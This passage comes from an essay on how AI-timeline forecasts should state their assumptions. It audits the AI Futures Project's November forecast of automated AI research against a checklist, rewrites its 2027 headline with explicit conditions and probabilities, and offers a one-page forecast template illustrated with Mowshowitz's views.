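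| Input labels | Partly | Reports METR's 80% as a guess and warns that staff may overstate their own speedup. Doesn't label each input to the full model. |
| Two equation shapes | Yes | Uses a straight line, an exponential and a full model with feedback. |
| Percentiles and decision dates | Partly | The summary gives medians, calls SAR likely in 2027 and gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance before 2028. |
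| Omissions and direction | Yes | Says that the simple extrapolations leave out further automation, which would make dates earlier. |
| Model output and final view | Yes | Gives the forecasters' own views separately from each method's date. |
| Code and archive | Yes | Links to the dated August forecast. Gould and Bostock could run the project's model three weeks later. |
| Evidence and remodelling | Partly | Names METR's report as the biggest single cause and keeps the old equations. Doesn't give the other causes a size. |
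| Confidential inputs | Yes | Separates the 1.9x, which has a public curve behind it, from the 80% and the 1.7x. |
| Policy positions | Yes | Calls for a pause near the top. |
| Outside reviews | Partly | Asks readers for corrections. |

The update meets six items in full and the other five in part, which is better than most published forecasts would do. It also reports some tests that the checklist doesn't ask for. One method extrapolates how much extra speedup each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index brings. It gives December 2027 if staff reports of their own speedup are accurate, and July 2027 if AI was giving no meaningful help a year earlier, so one doubtful assumption about the past shifts the date by five months. The forecasters also ran the full model with a second requirement, that AI was already speeding up progress by 1.2x in May, which made the dates later.

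The weakest point is the missing evidence on bottlenecks, which the forecasters can flag but only Anthropic can supply. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A forecast for 2027 depends heavily on that finding, because a bottleneck would push it back to the later dates. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version.

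### Rewriting the headline

Lifland and colleagues titled the post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". According to its summary, they all think SAR will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

The title leaves out the condition, and this could reverse its meaning. Suppose "likely" means 60%, and that a serious slowdown has a 30% chance and would cut the probability to 10%. The overall probability is then

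0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 10% = 45%

With these numbers, SAR would be likely in 2027 if nobody slowed down and unlikely when all futures count.

"Likely" is also vague. An IPCC author could use the word only for a probability of at least 66%, but in ordinary English it might mean 51%. Mowshowitz disagreed with the forecast and put SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". His estimate is close to the forecasters' if they meant 55%, but far from it if they meant 80%.

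Forecasters should also put a number on "substantial" when they refer to a substantial slowdown. By Lifland's estimates, the training delay and the 14-day waiting period that Anthropic announced three weeks later move the milestones by days or weeks. If the forecasters defined a substantial slowdown as one that delays SAR by at least three months, Anthropic's measures wouldn't count, and everyone would know that the forecast still applied.

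With those changes, the headline could become a short paragraph:

> We think it more likely than not that AI will be able to replace a leading company's human researchers by the end of 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI development enough to delay this milestone by three months. Our methods give median dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Our confidence is low because the forecast relies mainly on one assessment of one company, and most of the evidence for AI's share of the speedup is confidential. We favour a pause in AI development.

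Each forecaster would replace "more likely than not" with a percentage and add 10th and 90th percentiles. "Low" confidence is a judgement, and the forecasters might prefer "medium" because several methods give 2027 or soon after. The paragraph could also show how much the forecast depends on METR's guess. If AI caused 40% of the acceleration instead of 80%, it would contribute a speedup of 1.36x instead of about 1.7x, and the forecasters could report the date that the full model gives for that value.

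### Speed, attention and fairness

The checklist would have delayed the November update, and documentation already causes delays. The AI Futures Project said in August that its second-quarter update was late partly because implementing and documenting changes to the model took time. The National Academies recommended five years between updates for the social cost of carbon, which would be far too long for AI. But much of the checklist takes only minutes, since a forecaster who has run a simulation already has the percentiles and knows which inputs were guesses. The COVID-19 teams submitted full distributions every week during an epidemic. Reviews and a breakdown of the changes take longer, though Greenblatt's three hours suggest that even a review can be quick. Forecasters can add both within a month and note the date they were added.

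A more serious objection is that few people read caveats. On the day *AI 2027* came out, Astral Codex Ten explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, but the scenario kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because it "would be annoying to change". Newspapers later missed the distinction. In a 2014 study by David Budescu and colleagues, people in 24 countries took the IPCC's phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended. People did better when the numbers appeared beside the words, so a qualification is most likely to be understood if it is part of the claim itself.

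Some journalists do pass caveats on. A Chinese news report on the November update, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), included the no-slowdown condition, gave three of the median dates, described METR's 80% as subjective and devoted a section to what Anthropic had removed. The only claim in its headline was that a superhuman AI researcher may arrive next year. The writer could report the caveats because METR and the forecasters had stated them plainly. Critics also use caveats, and when one critic finds an error, it can be corrected for everyone.

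The checklist is also unfair to people who build models. A forecaster who publishes code and equations can fail the checklist on either, while someone who announces a date in an interview gives readers nothing to inspect. If readers count failures, forecasters are safest when they explain nothing. Saltelli's kind of audit carries the same risk, because an auditor can only look for assumptions in a model that someone has written down.

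Readers can correct for this by treating a missing answer as a failure. An opinion with no stated reasons then fails most items, as it should, but that doesn't make it worthless. Todd found that when the heads of AI companies predicted something for the next six months, anyone who expected it in six to 18 months would have done well. Todd could work this out without seeing their reasoning because the predictions were specific and dated. An unexplained opinion can deserve some weight if the person giving it has a good record, but nobody has a record on takeoff yet.

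### A one-page version

A forecaster with little time or no model could answer eight questions on a single page. The example uses the views Mowshowitz published in November, which come from his judgement rather than a model of his own.

| Question | Mowshowitz, 18 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| What is the milestone? | An AI that can take over AI research (SAR) |
| What does the forecast assume? | For 2028, that nobody slows AI development. For 2027, unclear |
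| What are the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles? | The median is after 2027. No others given |
| How likely is it by the date that matters? | A little under 50% by the end of 2027. He would be surprised, "but not shocked", if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028 |
| Is this a calculation, a trend or a judgement? | A judgement, informed by what AI companies say about their own progress |
| What is the weakest part, and which way could it be wrong? | Small differences in how fast progress accelerates could move the date a long way in either direction |
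| What changed since the last forecast? | A minor move towards faster progress after METR's report |
| What do you want to happen? | More time before anyone builds superintelligence |

A forecaster can fill in most of the page without any equations. The largest gap in Mowshowitz's forecast is whether his "under 50%" for 2027 assumes no collective action to limit AI. He says such action would make the timelines longer, which suggests that it does, but he states the condition explicitly only for 2028. If the 2027 figure already allows for a slowdown, he may agree with the AI Futures Project after all.
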